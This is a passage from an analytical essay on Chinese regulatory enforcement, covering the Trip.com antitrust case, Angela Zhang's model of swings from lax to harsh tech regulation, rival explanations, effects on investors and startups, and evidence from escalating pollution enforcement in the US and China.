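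Ng's diagnosis rests on the one company whose failure to comply became a national case. If the other four platforms interviewed in Guizhou (Tongcheng, Douyin, Meituan and Fliggy) changed their practices afterward, the interview worked on four companies out of five with little effort from regulators. What they did is not public, so neither side can use it as evidence. Hotels could help by reporting whether each platform's demands changed between August 2025 and January 2026.

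The favorable reading also assumes that the failed interviews led SAMR to act, which is uncertain. Neither interview was a step in the national ladder, and Ng describes SAMR's investigation as independent of Guizhou's. Xinhua's *Chinese regulator fines Ctrip operator for monopoly abuses* (2026) reports that SAMR received multiple complaints about Trip.com in 2025. If those complaints were enough to prompt an investigation, SAMR would have acted without the interviews. The case shows that SAMR can move quickly once it decides to, but it gives much less reason to think that a local warning can change a dominant platform's behavior.

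### Ng's four repairs

Ng wants interviews to lead to stronger action more predictably, and proposes four changes. Regulators would set clearer rules for when a case goes to SAMR, with some flexibility for different circumstances. They would publish each company's timetable for corrections. Independent auditors would check that companies had kept their promises, in addition to the government's monitoring. Repeated or serious failures to comply would lead to an immediate investigation, while minor violations would still get a milder response.

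The audits would probably have helped most with Trip.com. A hotel can see that its price has dropped, but an auditor with access to the software could check whether a tool was still running and whether Trip.com still penalized hotels in search results for using a rival. Publishing the timetable might also have worked. Investors reacted sharply in January, and if they had known in the autumn of 2025 that Trip.com was missing its deadlines, its shares might have fallen then.

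Automatic escalation would have saved only about five months on a violation that lasted around six years. If SAMR had opened its case on the day of the Guizhou interview and worked at the same pace, it would have punished Trip.com in mid-February 2026 instead of late July. To save more time, SAMR would have needed to find the conduct earlier, for example by asking hotels about exclusivity after the 2021 deadlines passed.

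It now has a similar opportunity. Yicai reported that SAMR and the tourism ministry held a guidance meeting for the whole hotel-booking industry on September 15, 2026, and that Trip.com then promised again to respect merchants' independence.

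## Why enforcement swung from lax to harsh

Chinese regulators had known for years about problems at Ant, Alibaba and Didi, and then moved against all three within eight months. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, who has developed the fullest explanation of this pattern, argues that both the long tolerance and the sudden severity arise because officials answer to the Communist Party leaders above them, while courts and the public have little power over them.

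### Why officials first do too little

In Zhang's account, the top leaders have great power but little time or expertise, so they leave most decisions to specialized agencies. When growth slowed after the 2008 financial crisis, the leaders looked to internet companies to revive it and said so publicly. An official's career depends on superiors' judgment, so punishing a company they were praising was risky, while waiting was usually safe. Agencies also competed for powers and paid attention mainly to their own narrow tasks, so the leaders were slow to learn of problems.

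Two laws from the same period show how much the leaders' signal mattered. The E-Commerce Law took five years and more than 100 public conferences. Alibaba and Tencent sent their views to President Xi Jinping and Premier Li Keqiang, who agreed that the law should help the industry develop, and legislators dropped or weakened many of the stricter duties for platforms. The Cybersecurity Law took one year, with only token consultation, because leaders saw it as a national security matter.

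Companies took advantage of the favorable climate by hiring former officials, paying for academic research and conferences, and exploiting questions that no agency wanted to answer. One such question was the legality of the variable interest entity, a structure that lets foreigners invest through contracts in Chinese internet businesses that the law restricts them from owning. Ministries avoided reviewing mergers that involved companies with this structure because a review might seem to legalize it. Zhang writes that Alibaba and Tencent therefore made hundreds of acquisitions without notifying the antitrust authority.

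The public could have warned leaders, but censorship limits complaints. Leaders allow some, partly to learn what local officials are hiding from them. But they often hear about a problem only when it is big enough to threaten social stability, as with the protests over Ezubao or the killings of Didi passengers.

### Why they then do too much

Once leaders decide that an industry is out of control, officials who act cautiously risk looking disloyal. In December 2020 the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body, made stronger antitrust enforcement a priority. SAMR opened its case against Alibaba less than two weeks later and finished it in under four months, though large antitrust cases can take years. Other agencies also brought actions.

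Courts did little to slow Chinese regulators down. Companies can challenge regulators in court, but few do, and Alibaba thanked the authorities for its record fine. In the United States, by contrast, where public pressure on technology companies was also high, a federal judge dismissed two antitrust suits against Facebook in June 2021.

Even so, companies kept some influence during the crackdown. SAMR's draft antitrust guidelines for platforms, published in November 2020, would have let the agency skip the difficult step of defining a company's market in some cases. The final version, published three months later, dropped that provision and gave companies more ways to justify their conduct. Zhang's account of overreach therefore fits the agencies' enforcement better than their written rules, which became milder as enforcement became harsher.

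### A controller with two settings

Zhang compares this style of government to bang-bang control, the engineering term for a controller that switches abruptly between two states. Suppose a heater can only be fully on or off, the target is 20 degrees, and the room warms or cools by one degree every ten minutes. With an accurate thermometer, the room stays close to 20. If the reading arrives 30 minutes late, the heater keeps running until the room reaches 23 degrees, then stays off until the room cools to 17.

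Chinese enforcement swung from lax to harsh because regulators learned of problems late and had no options between inaction and severe punishment. SAMR's graduated series of letters and notices provides those intermediate options, at least on paper, but it doesn't help regulators learn of problems sooner, which may be why it made so little difference to Trip.com.

In her 2024 book, *High Wire*, Zhang developed this account into what she calls the dynamic pyramid model, whose features are hierarchy, volatility and fragility. Hierarchy is the chain from leaders down through regulators and companies to the public. Volatility is the swing between doing very little and doing too much. Fragility is the main addition. As she told Hendrix (2024) in *How China Regulates Tech*, well-meant interventions cause a market backlash, and leaders are slow to notice the damage, then reverse course as abruptly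 as they began. She dates the crackdown to the roughly 18 months from late 2020 to early 2022.

The reversal can also contribute to the next crisis. Yan (2025), reviewing *High Wire*, describes a vicious cycle in which each intervention helps cause the next. Zhang finds the same sequence in China's response to Covid-19. Officials in Wuhan suppressed doctors' early warnings, then the government imposed severe lockdowns and later lifted the restrictions almost overnight.

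### What the rival explanations predict

Other writers see the crackdown as a power struggle in which Party leaders brought rich, independent businesspeople under control. It could also be ordinary regulatory lag, which American and European regulators know well. A third explanation comes from pollution control. In *Clean Air at What Cost?*, the political scientist Denise van der Kamp describes "blunt force regulation", in which the state imposes crude restrictions on a whole group of companies, including those that obey the law.

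These explanations overlap, but they lead us to expect different things.

| Explanation | Why regulators waited | Whom they should then hit | What should happen afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang's model | Leaders favored the industry and heard little bad news | Companies across the industry that has lost favor | Easing, followed by another cycle |
| Power politics | The companies were useful and not yet threatening | Rich or defiant owners, whether or not they did the most harm | Lasting state influence inside the companies |
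| Ordinary lag | Officials needed time to understand a new business | The worst offenders, in slow cases | Stricter rules that regulators apply routinely |
| Blunt force regulation | Local officials protected companies | Everyone, including companies that comply | A return to old habits |

### Power and private wealth

The choice of targets is some of the best evidence for the power explanation. The Japan Times (2023) contrasts Xi's harsh treatment of internet companies with the priority he gave to developing homegrown semiconductors. The state has also gained a lasting presence in some of the companies. In The Strategist's *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*, Zhang describes "golden shares", stakes in key subsidiaries that give government-backed investors more say over content and other business decisions. Didi's reported defiance over its listing brought it far harsher consequences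 than two passengers' deaths had.

A milder explanation is that Beijing was steering the economy. Hofman (2021), in *China's crackdown aims to reorient its tech sector*, argued that China wanted to move the sector from the consumer internet to "hard tech". The Diplomat's *China's Tech Crackdown Could Give It an Edge* (2022) similarly suggests that curbs on cryptocurrency and online tutoring would free capital for making microprocessors. It adds that many of the measures could serve both Xi's interests and the country's.

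Neither version explains peer-to-peer lending well. Most of those platforms were small, and few of their owners could have threatened anyone in Beijing, yet regulators tolerated them for years and then closed them all. Regulators also had reason to stop Alibaba from bullying merchants, whether or not they had a plan for semiconductors. Zhang told Hendrix that the crackdown came mostly from genuine regulatory concern, with some politics mixed in. That seems about right for which problems regulators chose to address, but politics probably had more to do with how harshly they treated particular companies.

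### Ordinary delay

Zhang accepts that regulatory lag is common everywhere. New products fall outside existing laws, and officials need time to see what is going wrong. This explains much of China's tolerance but not all of it, because American and British regulators intervened in peer-to-peer lending while it was still small.

This explanation is much worse at accounting for the speed of the turn. In May 2020 the State Council was promising tolerance, and by Christmas SAMR was investigating Alibaba. Investors also seem to have reacted differently to Chinese and European enforcement. *Google and Alibaba's Different Stock Performances after Antitrust Investigations* found that Alibaba's shares did significantly worse after its most serious investigation than Google's did after the European Commission's. Google's share price kept reaching new highs during a decade of European enforcement, while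 Alibaba lost more than half its value. Share prices reflect what investors fear, so this is only indirect evidence about enforcement.

SAMR took about as long to punish Trip.com's exclusive deals as it had taken with Alibaba's. If it had been slow with Alibaba only because it was still working out the law, it should have been quicker with Trip.com.

### Campaigns and blunt force

Chinese officials have a long tradition of campaigns, concentrated bursts of enforcement backed by propaganda. The Party relied on them during its revolutionary years, when it had no state institutions to carry out its policies. Many scholars argue that agencies run campaigns today because they have too few staff to enforce a law all year, so they try to scare everyone into compliance with one big push.

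Van der Kamp doubts this, at least for pollution. The central government had money, added environmental staff year after year and installed devices that measured factory emissions in real time, but it lacked control over local officials. Beijing would struggle to check whether a city was correctly policing hundreds of different factories, but it could easily see whether they had stopped running. Van der Kamp argues in *Blunt Force Regulation and Bureaucratic Control* (2023) that such shutdowns are meant more to scare bureaucrats into obeying the center than to scare polluters. She told Made in China Journal, in *Clean Air at What Cost?* (2023), that leaders turn to them especially after prolonged failures.

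Her main example began with a summons like the interviews described earlier. In February 2015 the environment ministry called in the mayor of Linyi, in Shandong province, after inspectors found major violations at 13 of the city's 15 largest companies. Five days later the city ordered 57 large factories to stop production, including some that regulators had confirmed were obeying the law, and told 412 more to cut output. Fine-particle pollution fell by 25% between January and May. An official later estimated that the orders led to 60,000 lost jobs and CNY100 billion in defaulted loans, and a looming debt crisis forced the city to lift the ban after several months.

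This closely fits how peer-to-peer lending ended. Beijing could check that no platforms remained far more easily than it could check that local governments were supervising them well. Platforms that wanted to comply closed along with the fraudulent ones.

This explanation fits Ant and Alibaba poorly. Regulators gave Ant detailed instructions and kept its services running, and they fined Alibaba for specific conduct. Perhaps this was because there were only a few giants, so national agencies could deal with them directly without relying on local officials. If so, we should expect indiscriminate closures mainly in industries with many small companies under local supervision.

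Zhang's model covers the widest range of cases, but blunt force regulation better explains what happened to the one industry that regulators abolished. The two explanations imply different remedies. Better reporting would help if the main problem is that leaders hear bad news too late. But if local officials are ignoring problems that everyone already knows about, better reporting would do little until someone could hold those officials to account.

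### What reviewers of *High Wire* question

The hardest part of Zhang's theory to confirm is that bad news reaches top leaders late. The central bank knew about peer-to-peer lenders' bad practices by 2013, and by 2018 it was drafting rules that would cover Ant. Perhaps none of this reached the top leaders in a form they noticed, but they certainly knew about peer-to-peer lending after Ezubao collapsed, and the industry survived for almost five more years. Internal reports to the leadership would settle the question, but outsiders can't see them.

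In a review for Pacific Affairs, Yeo finds the feedback loop in *High Wire* persuasive but asks when a swing should occur. Yeo also wonders whether generative AI will go through the same cycle, and leaves the conditions for a shift to future research. This is a serious gap, because a model that attributes tolerance, severity and renewed tolerance to the same hierarchy can fit almost any history afterward and gives a company or an investor little help in predicting the next shift.

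Yeo also sees a paradox in Zhang's treatment of the CAC, which the book presents as a politically powerful "supra-regulator" that lacks capacity. Both could be true, because an agency may have the power to remove an app overnight but too few staff to inspect thousands of apps. Such an agency would find drastic action easier than routine supervision.

Yan's more basic objection is to the word "regulation", which Yan thinks suggests something closer to Western practice than what happens in China. When Yan did research there more than a decade ago, online companies typically kept a room for the police, who could take control of an office by unplugging its broadband connection. On this view, the state had the power to command companies all along, and in 2020 it became more willing to use that power. Yan also finds Zhang too diplomatic about Xi's personal role, which makes it harder to judge the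 book against the power explanation. Zhang collected more than 1,000 court judgments involving large platforms but used few of them, though they might have shown how often courts side with the companies.

### What investors lost

China's technology giants lost market value before regulators imposed any penalty. SAMR's draft guidelines wiped $260 billion from their value in two days (McGregor, 2020, *Beijing’s new antitrust rules have cost Chinese tech giants $260 billion*). When SAMR announced the Alibaba investigation in a single sentence on its website, the company's shares fell more than 13% the next day. Zhang puts the loss at over $100 billion, more than 35 times the eventual fine. The shares rose when SAMR announced the fine, apparently because investors had feared worse.

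Some of that fall could have come from the wider market. An event study tries to remove the market's effect by comparing a share's actual return with the return expected from market movements. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) reports an event study in which Alibaba's unexplained loss ranged from 8.62% to 18.18%.

Estimates of the market value lost over the whole crackdown are much rougher. The Strategist gives more than $1 trillion and The Diplomat $1.5 trillion, but neither separates the crackdown's effect from other causes of share price changes in those months. For comparison, the five largest Chinese internet companies had a combined value of $1.87 trillion in 2021, according to City University of Hong Kong's *Regulating Big Tech in China*.

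A fall in share prices doesn't necessarily mean the economy was harmed. If Alibaba had been earning extra profit by keeping merchants off rival platforms, ending the practice should lower its value, and merchants and rival platforms would gain some of what its shareholders lost. The effect on new companies is a better test of whether the crackdown helped competition.

### What happened to startups

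Many startups expected to benefit from the crackdown. In BloombergQuint's *China's Startups Hope Tech Crackdown Creates New Opportunities*, an investment manager said that venture capitalists used to drop deals for fear that a giant would enter the same business, and that the new rules had eased that fear.

The most careful study, *When Platform Antitrust Chills Entrepreneurship* by Rong, Sokol and colleagues, found the opposite. It compared 41 industries in which six large platforms had been heavily involved to 127 in which they had not, over the year before and the year after SAMR's guidelines took effect in February 2021. Venture investments in the exposed industries fell by 22.66% relative to the others, and the number of new firms fell by 17.37%. Early-stage funding shrank the most. New firms in the exposed industries also became less likely to resemble the large platforms, perhaps because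 founders wanted to avoid attention.

The word "relative" is important here. The raw averages come from the 2023 draft, *Antitrust Platform Tech Regulation and Competition*, by Rong, Sokol and colleagues. It covered 19,196 startups and 16,984 investments, excluding investments by the six platforms.

| Monthly average per industry | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investments, exposed industries | 3.43 | 3.08 | −10% |
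| Investments, other industries | 3.84 | 5.18 | +35% |
| New firms, exposed industries | 5.91 | 2.90 | −51% |
| New firms, other industries | 5.84 | 3.93 | −33% |

Investment in the exposed industries fell only slightly, and the drop was not statistically significant. Most of the gap opened because investment grew elsewhere. If investors moved money from shopping apps to other Chinese industries, each move lowered investment in one group and raised it in the other, so the comparison would overstate the loss to startups as a whole. New firms became scarcer everywhere, which suggests that the guidelines were not the only cause.

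Other checks supported the result. The two groups had moved together before February 2021, and when the researchers picked 41 industries at random 500 times, the average effect was close to zero. China's restrictions on private tutoring in July 2021 could have distorted the comparison, but removing six education industries cut the estimated effect on new firms by only about a fifth. The draft's headline figures were larger, at 26.73% and 18.72%, because they were logarithmic estimates reported directly as percentages. Converted exactly, they come to about 23% and 17%, close to the later figures.

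Venture funding in China reached a record in 2021, about 50% above the $86.7 billion of the year before, according to The Japan Times (2022). This does not necessarily contradict the study, because investors were turning to semiconductors, robotics and business software, which is consistent with a loss of interest in platform industries.

Science|Business' *China is turning away from a private-led system* reports that venture investment in China has declined since 2021 and fell to $33 billion in 2024. The crackdown was only one of several causes. ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* also attributes the decline to 2018 asset-management rules, which restricted the largest source of domestic private funding, and to the withdrawal of foreign money. US dollar funds fell from nearly 14% of Chinese venture fundraising in 2021 to barely 1% by early 2025.

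The largest reported decline is also the least reliable figure. Fortune (2024) cites data from the research firm IT Juzi in which the number of new companies fell from 51,302 in 2018 to 1,202 in 2023. IT Juzi's chief executive responded that the data did not cover all startups. Rong and colleagues had already found this gap in the two years they studied, when IT Juzi listed 7,484 new companies and a competing database listed 19,196. The reported peak in 2018 also came two years before the crackdown.

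### Was the suddenness to blame?

If enforcement itself discourages investment, regulators have to weigh investment against protecting the public, but if investors mainly dislike surprises, steadier enforcement could protect the public with less harm to investment. Rong and colleagues favor uncertainty as the explanation, but their study can't separate its effect from that of the new rules, because the rules and their sudden arrival affected the same industries at the same time.

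American evidence suggests that regular enforcement can help startups. *The Effect of Antitrust Enforcement on Venture Capital Investments* (2023) found that venture capitalists invested significantly less in areas where startups had less protection from antitrust enforcers. The effect was stronger in concentrated industries, where a dominant company has more chances to harm a newcomer.

However, *The Short-Run Effects of the Cybersecurity Law on Venture Capital Investment* (Liu, Sengstschmid and Dou, 2024) found a sizable drop in investment after China's Cybersecurity Law, which passed in 2016 and took effect in 2017. Companies had months to prepare for the law, so surprise can't explain all of the harm. The suddenness of the 2020 crackdown probably made things worse, but nobody has measured by how much.

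### Why famous cases can't show how often warnings fail

All the companies in the preceding sections became famous because something went badly wrong. When a company receives a warning and quietly changes its behavior, there is no scandal, no record fine and usually no news story. We therefore can't use the well-known cases to estimate how often warnings fail.

Suppose regulators interview 1,000 companies and 950 comply. Of the 50 that don't, five cause national scandals. Anyone who studies only those five will find that the warning failed every time, although the true failure rate was 5%. There might still have been five scandals if only 500 companies had complied, so the scandals alone can't show how often warnings fail. The Guizhou interview presents the same problem on a smaller scale, because we know only how Trip.com responded.

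Counting the companies that never got into trouble again would create the opposite error, because some of them may have kept breaking the rules undetected or pretended to comply, as the CAC accused Didi of doing. A simple failure rate could also mislead if the few companies that ignore warnings are the largest ones, because they can do the most harm.

Zhang's theory has a similar problem. She developed it to explain a crackdown, then applied it to other policies that swung dramatically, including those on tutoring and property. The theory would be stronger if someone listed every industry the State Council has promoted since 2015 and counted how many faced a crackdown, how many saw rules tighten gradually, and how many had no serious trouble.

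The famous cases are good evidence that warnings can fail for years at a company with hundreds of millions of users, and they show how this happens. To estimate how often it happens, researchers would need records of routine warnings to ordinary companies and follow-up inspections showing which companies had changed.

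## Where warning first has worked: pollution enforcement

Air pollution is one of the few fields in which researchers can track ordinary violators as well as notorious ones. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) keeps inspection and penalty records on more than 100,000 industrial plants, and Chinese monitoring stations report air quality every hour. The American records suggest that starting gently and getting tougher with repeat violators works much better than treating all violators alike. The Chinese environment ministry's warnings to city governments seem to improve air quality quickly, but usually not for long.

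### The enforcement pyramid

The best-known argument for warning first comes from *Responsive Regulation*, a 1992 book by the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite. They picture a regulator's options as a pyramid. Officials start by explaining the rule and trying to persuade the company to follow it, according to Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation in practice* (2020). If that fails, they move up to warning letters, then civil penalties, then criminal penalties, and finally revoking the company's license. The base is widest because officials use the cheap, gentle measures most often.

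John Braithwaite's *Responsive regulation* says officials should normally keep trying the lower steps until those fail. The upper steps matter even when unused, because a company that knows the regulator can use them has a reason to cooperate early. The middle steps matter too. If a regulator can only do nothing or close a company, few companies will believe it would close them over a minor violation.

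The argument assumes that the regulator and the company deal with each other repeatedly, that officials can tell when persuasion has failed, and that the company believes they would escalate to the harshest penalty. It also assumes that when a lenient response fails, the resulting harm is small enough to repair or tolerate.

Braithwaite (2005), in *Responsive regulation and developing economics*, accepts that the threat at the top of the pyramid is expensive to maintain and requires a capable state, which many developing countries lack. He still thinks the pyramid is promising for them, because persuasion and public pressure cost less than direct state control. Detection is a separate problem. Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really responsive regulation*, point to extensive research on how inspectors negotiate once they arrive at a site, but regulators cannot use even the lowest level of the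 pyramid on a company that no inspector visits.

### Why a lighter first penalty can make sense

Economists found leniency harder to justify. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) surveys the standard theory, in which a company breaks a rule if its gain exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of punishment. If the regulator can set that expected penalty equal to the harm, the same fine is right for every violation, whatever the company's record. A lighter first penalty makes sense only if one of the theory's assumptions is wrong.

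One possibility is that many first violations are accidents. George Stigler suggested this in 1970, and later economists built models on it. If honest companies sometimes break rules by mistake, a heavy first fine mostly hurts companies it could not have deterred. A company that breaks the same rule twice is more likely to have done it on purpose. These models assume that the regulator can't tell from a single case whether a violation was deliberate.

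Mitchell Polinsky and Daniel Rubinfeld assumed instead that every offense is deliberate but that some people are more strongly tempted than others, in ways the state can't observe. Each person in their model can offend up to twice. A person deciding whether to offend for the first time also considers the fine for a second offense, which matters most to those who expect to offend again. A higher fine for the second offense therefore adds the most deterrence for the people who need it most. This works only if people look ahead, and even then a flat fine does as well or better under some assumptions about what offenders gain.

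Winston Harrington's 1988 model addressed a puzzle that Heyes and Rickman describe in *Regulatory dealing*. The EPA rarely pursued the violations it saw, and the expected fine was small compared with the cost of complying, yet firms often complied. Harrington proposed that regulators sort firms into two groups by their records. They rarely inspect firms with good records and punish them lightly, and they treat those with bad records more harshly. A firm caught violating moves to the bad group and can return to the good one by complying.

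Suppose complying costs a plant CNY10 million a quarter. Plants with good records have a 10% chance of an inspection each quarter, and a plant caught violating pays nothing but moves to the bad list. On that list the chance of an inspection is 50%, the fine is CNY4 million, and a plant that passes an inspection returns to the good list. A plant that never complies will end up on the bad list permanently and lose an average of CNY2 million a quarter in fines. A plant that complies only while on the bad list spends an average of CNY20 million over two quarters, then violates without a fine for an average of ten, which averages CNY1.7 million a quarter. Complying while on the bad list is therefore cheaper, even though the fine alone is too small to justify it.

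Economists call this effect enforcement leverage. It lets a regulator with weak penalties get some compliance, but the plant in this example still violates the rules in ten quarters out of twelve. That is a good result if the harm is a little extra smoke and the plant would otherwise never comply, but a terrible one if any of those ten quarters could cause a catastrophe.

Harrington assumed that all firms have the same compliance costs and that the regulator knows what they are. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, showed that the results don't necessarily hold when the regulator is unsure of those costs. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, had laboratory participants move between two inspection groups like Harrington's. Participants' compliance changed less sharply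 than the theory predicted, which the researchers attribute to limits on how well people calculate. Heyes and Rickman offer another explanation for the puzzle, in which the agency tolerates some violations in exchange for better compliance elsewhere.

### What escalation is worth under the US Clean Air Act

The strongest evidence that escalation works in practice is from *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020). The paper estimates that damage from air pollution would rise by 164% if the EPA stopped treating repeat violators more harshly but collected the same total in fines.

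Under the Clean Air Act, the EPA and state agencies classify each plant as in compliance, a regular violator or a "high priority violator", a status for serious or repeated violations. In 2011, for example, workers at a Texas oil refinery closed a valve that should have stayed open. Pressure built up and a pipeline leaked benzene, and the refinery became a high priority violator. The next year it had a small release similar to ones before the leak, but its fine was twice as high because of its status. It lost that status in 2013, after making two investments in pollution control.

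The details come from an earlier version of the study, Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer's 2018 working paper (revised in 2019). It covers 107,705 plants in the seven most polluting industrial sectors from 2007 to 2013, in more than 2.3 million quarterly observations. The table shows how treatment differed by status. Its average fines include the many plants that paid nothing.

| Status | Chance of inspection in a quarter | Chance of a fine | Average fine | Chance the plant invested in pollution control |
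|---|---|---|---|---|
| In compliance | 8.5% | 0.15% | $40 | not counted |
| Regular violator | 23.4% | 2.75% | $610 | 4.9% |
| High priority violator | 39.6% | 11.9% | $8,050 | 17.5% |

Most plants never experienced the harsher treatment. Over the whole period, 88.4% stayed in compliance and only 4.2% ever became high priority violators, although the records don't include undetected violations.

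The table alone can't show that escalation caused plants to invest, since the worst polluters also had the most to fix. The researchers therefore built a model of a plant's decisions. Each quarter the regulator decides whether to inspect, learns something about the plant's emissions, and may find a violation, impose a fine or change the plant's status. A plant that is out of compliance then decides whether to invest. Investing costs money now but makes the plant more likely to return to compliance and avoid future fines and inspections. Investment does not always work. Among high priority violators that invested, about half were in compliance by the end of the next quarter and one in four still had high priority status.

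The researchers used the timing of plants' investments to infer how much each outcome mattered to them. A plant that keeps accepting fines, for example, probably finds investment expensive. In the version of the model where all plants have the same costs, an investment was equivalent to a fine of about $480,000. Each quarter of high priority status was equivalent to a fine of $10,900, on top of the actual fines and inspections. Stigma may explain part of that $10,900. Reporters had obtained and published the EPA's list of high priority violators that were slow to resolve their problems, which drew attention from politicians and environmental groups.

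The researchers then simulated other policies. These are the working paper's results for the version in which plants' costs differ. The published estimates are slightly different.

| Policy | Plants with high priority status | Average fine per plant per quarter | Pollution damage per plant per quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing escalation | 1.3% | $300 | $1.51 million |
| Same fine for all violators, total fines unchanged | 30.1% | $300 | $3.97 million |
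| Same fine for all violators, pollution unchanged | 2.7% | $1,900 | $1.51 million |
| High priority fines doubled | 1.0% | $350 | $1.47 million |
| Fines equal to the extra pollution damage | 1.7% | $54,760 | $1.31 million |

Without escalation, fines are too low to get the plants that find investment most costly to invest, so those plants stay in violation and accumulate in the worst category. A regulator using flat fines would have to collect over six times as much money to keep pollution at the same level. Doubling the fines for high priority violators adds little benefit, which suggests that the existing escalation was already steep enough to get most of it.

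These estimates are uncertain. The margin of error for the flat-fine simulation ranges from roughly a third more damage than under the existing policy to almost four times as much. The result also depends heavily on cost differences between plants. When the researchers assumed identical costs, damage rose only from $1.54 million to $1.87 million. Detailed pollution data were missing for most observations, so the researchers estimated damage largely from average emissions in each category. The model also assumes that plants correctly predict how regulators will treat them. This is a strong assumption even for the EPA and would be a much stronger one for China's internet regulators.

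The last row of the table shows that very high fines for everyone would have cut pollution damage by a further 13%. Escalation is therefore the best policy only if large fines create legal or political problems for the regulator. The EPA has reason to think they do, since the law caps its fines and it could lose political support by bankrupting plants over small infractions. Its leniency toward first violations is also limited. Regular violators pay fines, and some violations, such as operating without a required permit, put a plant directly into the high priority category.

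The American system is therefore a good example of graduated enforcement, but it gives little support for leaving every first violation unpunished. The online appendix to *Escalation of Scrutiny* explains the logic with a simple case in which violations strike plants at random and inspectors always find them. A fine can't prevent a violation that a plant didn't choose, but the threat of a larger fine later gives the plant a reason to repair the fault. Neither point holds when a company chooses to commit a violation and inspectors usually miss it.

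### When Beijing summons the mayors

China's environment ministry introduced its own version of the administrative interview in May 2014, for city officials who neglect their environmental duties. The 2015 summons to Linyi's mayor was for one of these interviews. Dialogue Earth's *Mayors try to improve air quality following summons to Beijing* reports that the mayors or deputy mayors of around ten cities responded with tough curbs on driving, construction and coal burning.

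The most detailed study of the interviews' effect on air quality is Jin and colleagues' *Evaluation of the Policy Effect of China's Environmental Interview System* (2021). They examined 48 interviews between 2014 and 2020 and matched each interviewed city with a nearby one whose air quality had followed a similar trend over the previous six months. They then looked for a sudden change in daily pollution around the interview, allowing for rain, snow, temperature, wind, working days and winter heating.

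In the four weeks after the air began to improve, fine-particle pollution (PM2.5) was about 42 micrograms per cubic meter lower than the earlier trend implied. PM2.5 in the matched cities did not change significantly. The improvement remained when the researchers excluded days on which the air quality index was just inside the official "good" range, where officials have the most reason to falsify readings. The researchers found no significant effect when they used weekly averages for the 26 weeks before and after.

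The figure of 42 is probably much too high. Cities respond at different speeds, so Jin and colleagues searched the ten days after each interview for the point at which the air improved, and measured the change from there rather than from the interview date. Pollution rises and falls with the weather, so anyone who picks the start of an improvement will find that pollution fell afterward, even if the interview did nothing. The comparison with matched cities would rule this out only if the researchers had picked those cities' dates in the same way. A simpler comparison in the same paper, without the search for a sudden break, put the reduction at only 3.4 micrograms.

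Another reason for doubt is that eleven of the interviews were about problems other than air pollution, and those cities' air improved almost as much as the others'. Perhaps frightened officials cleaned up everything at once. But an earlier study that Jin and colleagues cite found an improvement only where air pollution was among the problems the ministry raised, and both groups would also show similar gains if the method were picking up ordinary changes in the weather. According to Dialogue Earth, Zhengzhou's air began improving before its officials met the ministry. They may have acted when they learned of the summons, or the city may have been lucky.

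The 26-week result is weak evidence that the gains disappeared, because this kind of analysis estimates a jump at the dividing line and is poorly suited to measuring pollution six months later. *Evaluating the effects of campaign-style environmental governance* (Zhao, Zhang and Wang, 2020) compared changes in interviewed cities with changes in other cities and found that emissions fell only temporarily. The effect was largest in eastern China and weakest in the west. Five of the 43 places in Jin and colleagues' sample were interviewed twice, which also suggests that the gains didn't last.

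A Chinese-language study by Gao, Wang and Song (2023) examined the interviews' deterrent effect using data on 283 cities from 2005 to 2019. Interviews reduced industrial sulfur dioxide in the cities that received them, but this effect faded. The reduction in neighboring cities grew over time. One possible reason is that officials who have been interviewed in Beijing and kept their jobs fear the interviews less than officials who have not yet been called in. If so, an interview may do more to deter other cities than to reform the one that receives it.

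In a Chinese-language study of interviews and green innovation, Yu (2021) found that companies in interviewed areas produced more environmental innovations, mostly practical improvements to existing products and equipment. Some improvements could last after officials turn their attention elsewhere, since a new filter, for example, can keep working. The study did not measure how much pollution the innovations prevented.

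### Harsher inspections also wore off

The effect of a harsher measure also faded, so interviews may not fade merely because they are gentle. In 2016, China's central government began sending inspection teams whose findings could affect local leaders' promotions. A Chinese-language study of the inspections (Zhou, Feng and Chen, 2021) found that PM2.5 fell by 19.3% when a team arrived and rose by 18.1% when it left. If the second percentage is measured from the lower level, a city that started at 100 fell to about 81 and went back up to about 95, losing about three-quarters of its improvement.

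Using hourly pollution data from 1,577 monitoring stations, Tang, Wan and Yang (2025, in Chinese) found that companies also evaded inspectors by moving polluting production to late at night. Pollution growth jumped after the inspectors left. The researchers recommend surprise checks at night and less predictable return visits.

Some improvements lasted. *Campaign-style governance of air pollution in China* studied 285 cities from 2013 to 2019 and found that coarse particles and sulfur dioxide did not rebound after the inspectors left, although PM2.5 and several other pollutants did. Still, inspections that threatened officials' careers had much the same weakness as interviews, so severity doesn't seem to explain the difference between China and the United States.

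The rules for ending the pressure were probably more important. An American plant stays a high priority violator, with more inspections and higher fines, until it has resolved all its violations, so it gains nothing by waiting or by shutting down a production line for a month. A Chinese mayor under pressure for a few weeks can get better readings by stopping construction or closing factories, then let them resume when the pressure ends. Replacing boilers or inspecting hundreds of plants properly takes longer and costs more. The comparison is loose, since the American system targets plants and the Chinese system targets the governments that supervise them, but it suggests that a warning should stay in force until someone has checked the repair.

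### A warning, a fine and a chance of disaster

Regulators can tolerate some delay in enforcing pollution rules because most of the harm builds up gradually. A simple example shows what changes when a violation could also cause an irreversible disaster.

Suppose a violation earns a company CNY10 million a quarter, and the regulator has a 20% chance of detecting it each quarter. If detection brings an immediate fine, the expected cost of violating is 20% of the fine. The company will obey only if that cost exceeds CNY10 million, so the fine must be more than CNY50 million. This assumes that the company knows the odds, cares only about money and keeps what it earned.

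If the first detection brings only a warning, the company faces no fine until after that warning, so nothing deters it from violating at first. On average, it can violate for five quarters and earn CNY50 million before it is warned. After the warning, it will stop only if the chance of a fine in a quarter multiplied by the size of the fine exceeds the CNY10 million it earns each quarter by violating. If the regulator watches the warned company closely and has a 50% chance of catching and fining it, the fine must exceed CNY20 million. If the company thinks there is only a 5% chance that anyone will follow up, as Trip.com may have thought after its two local interviews, the fine must exceed CNY200 million.

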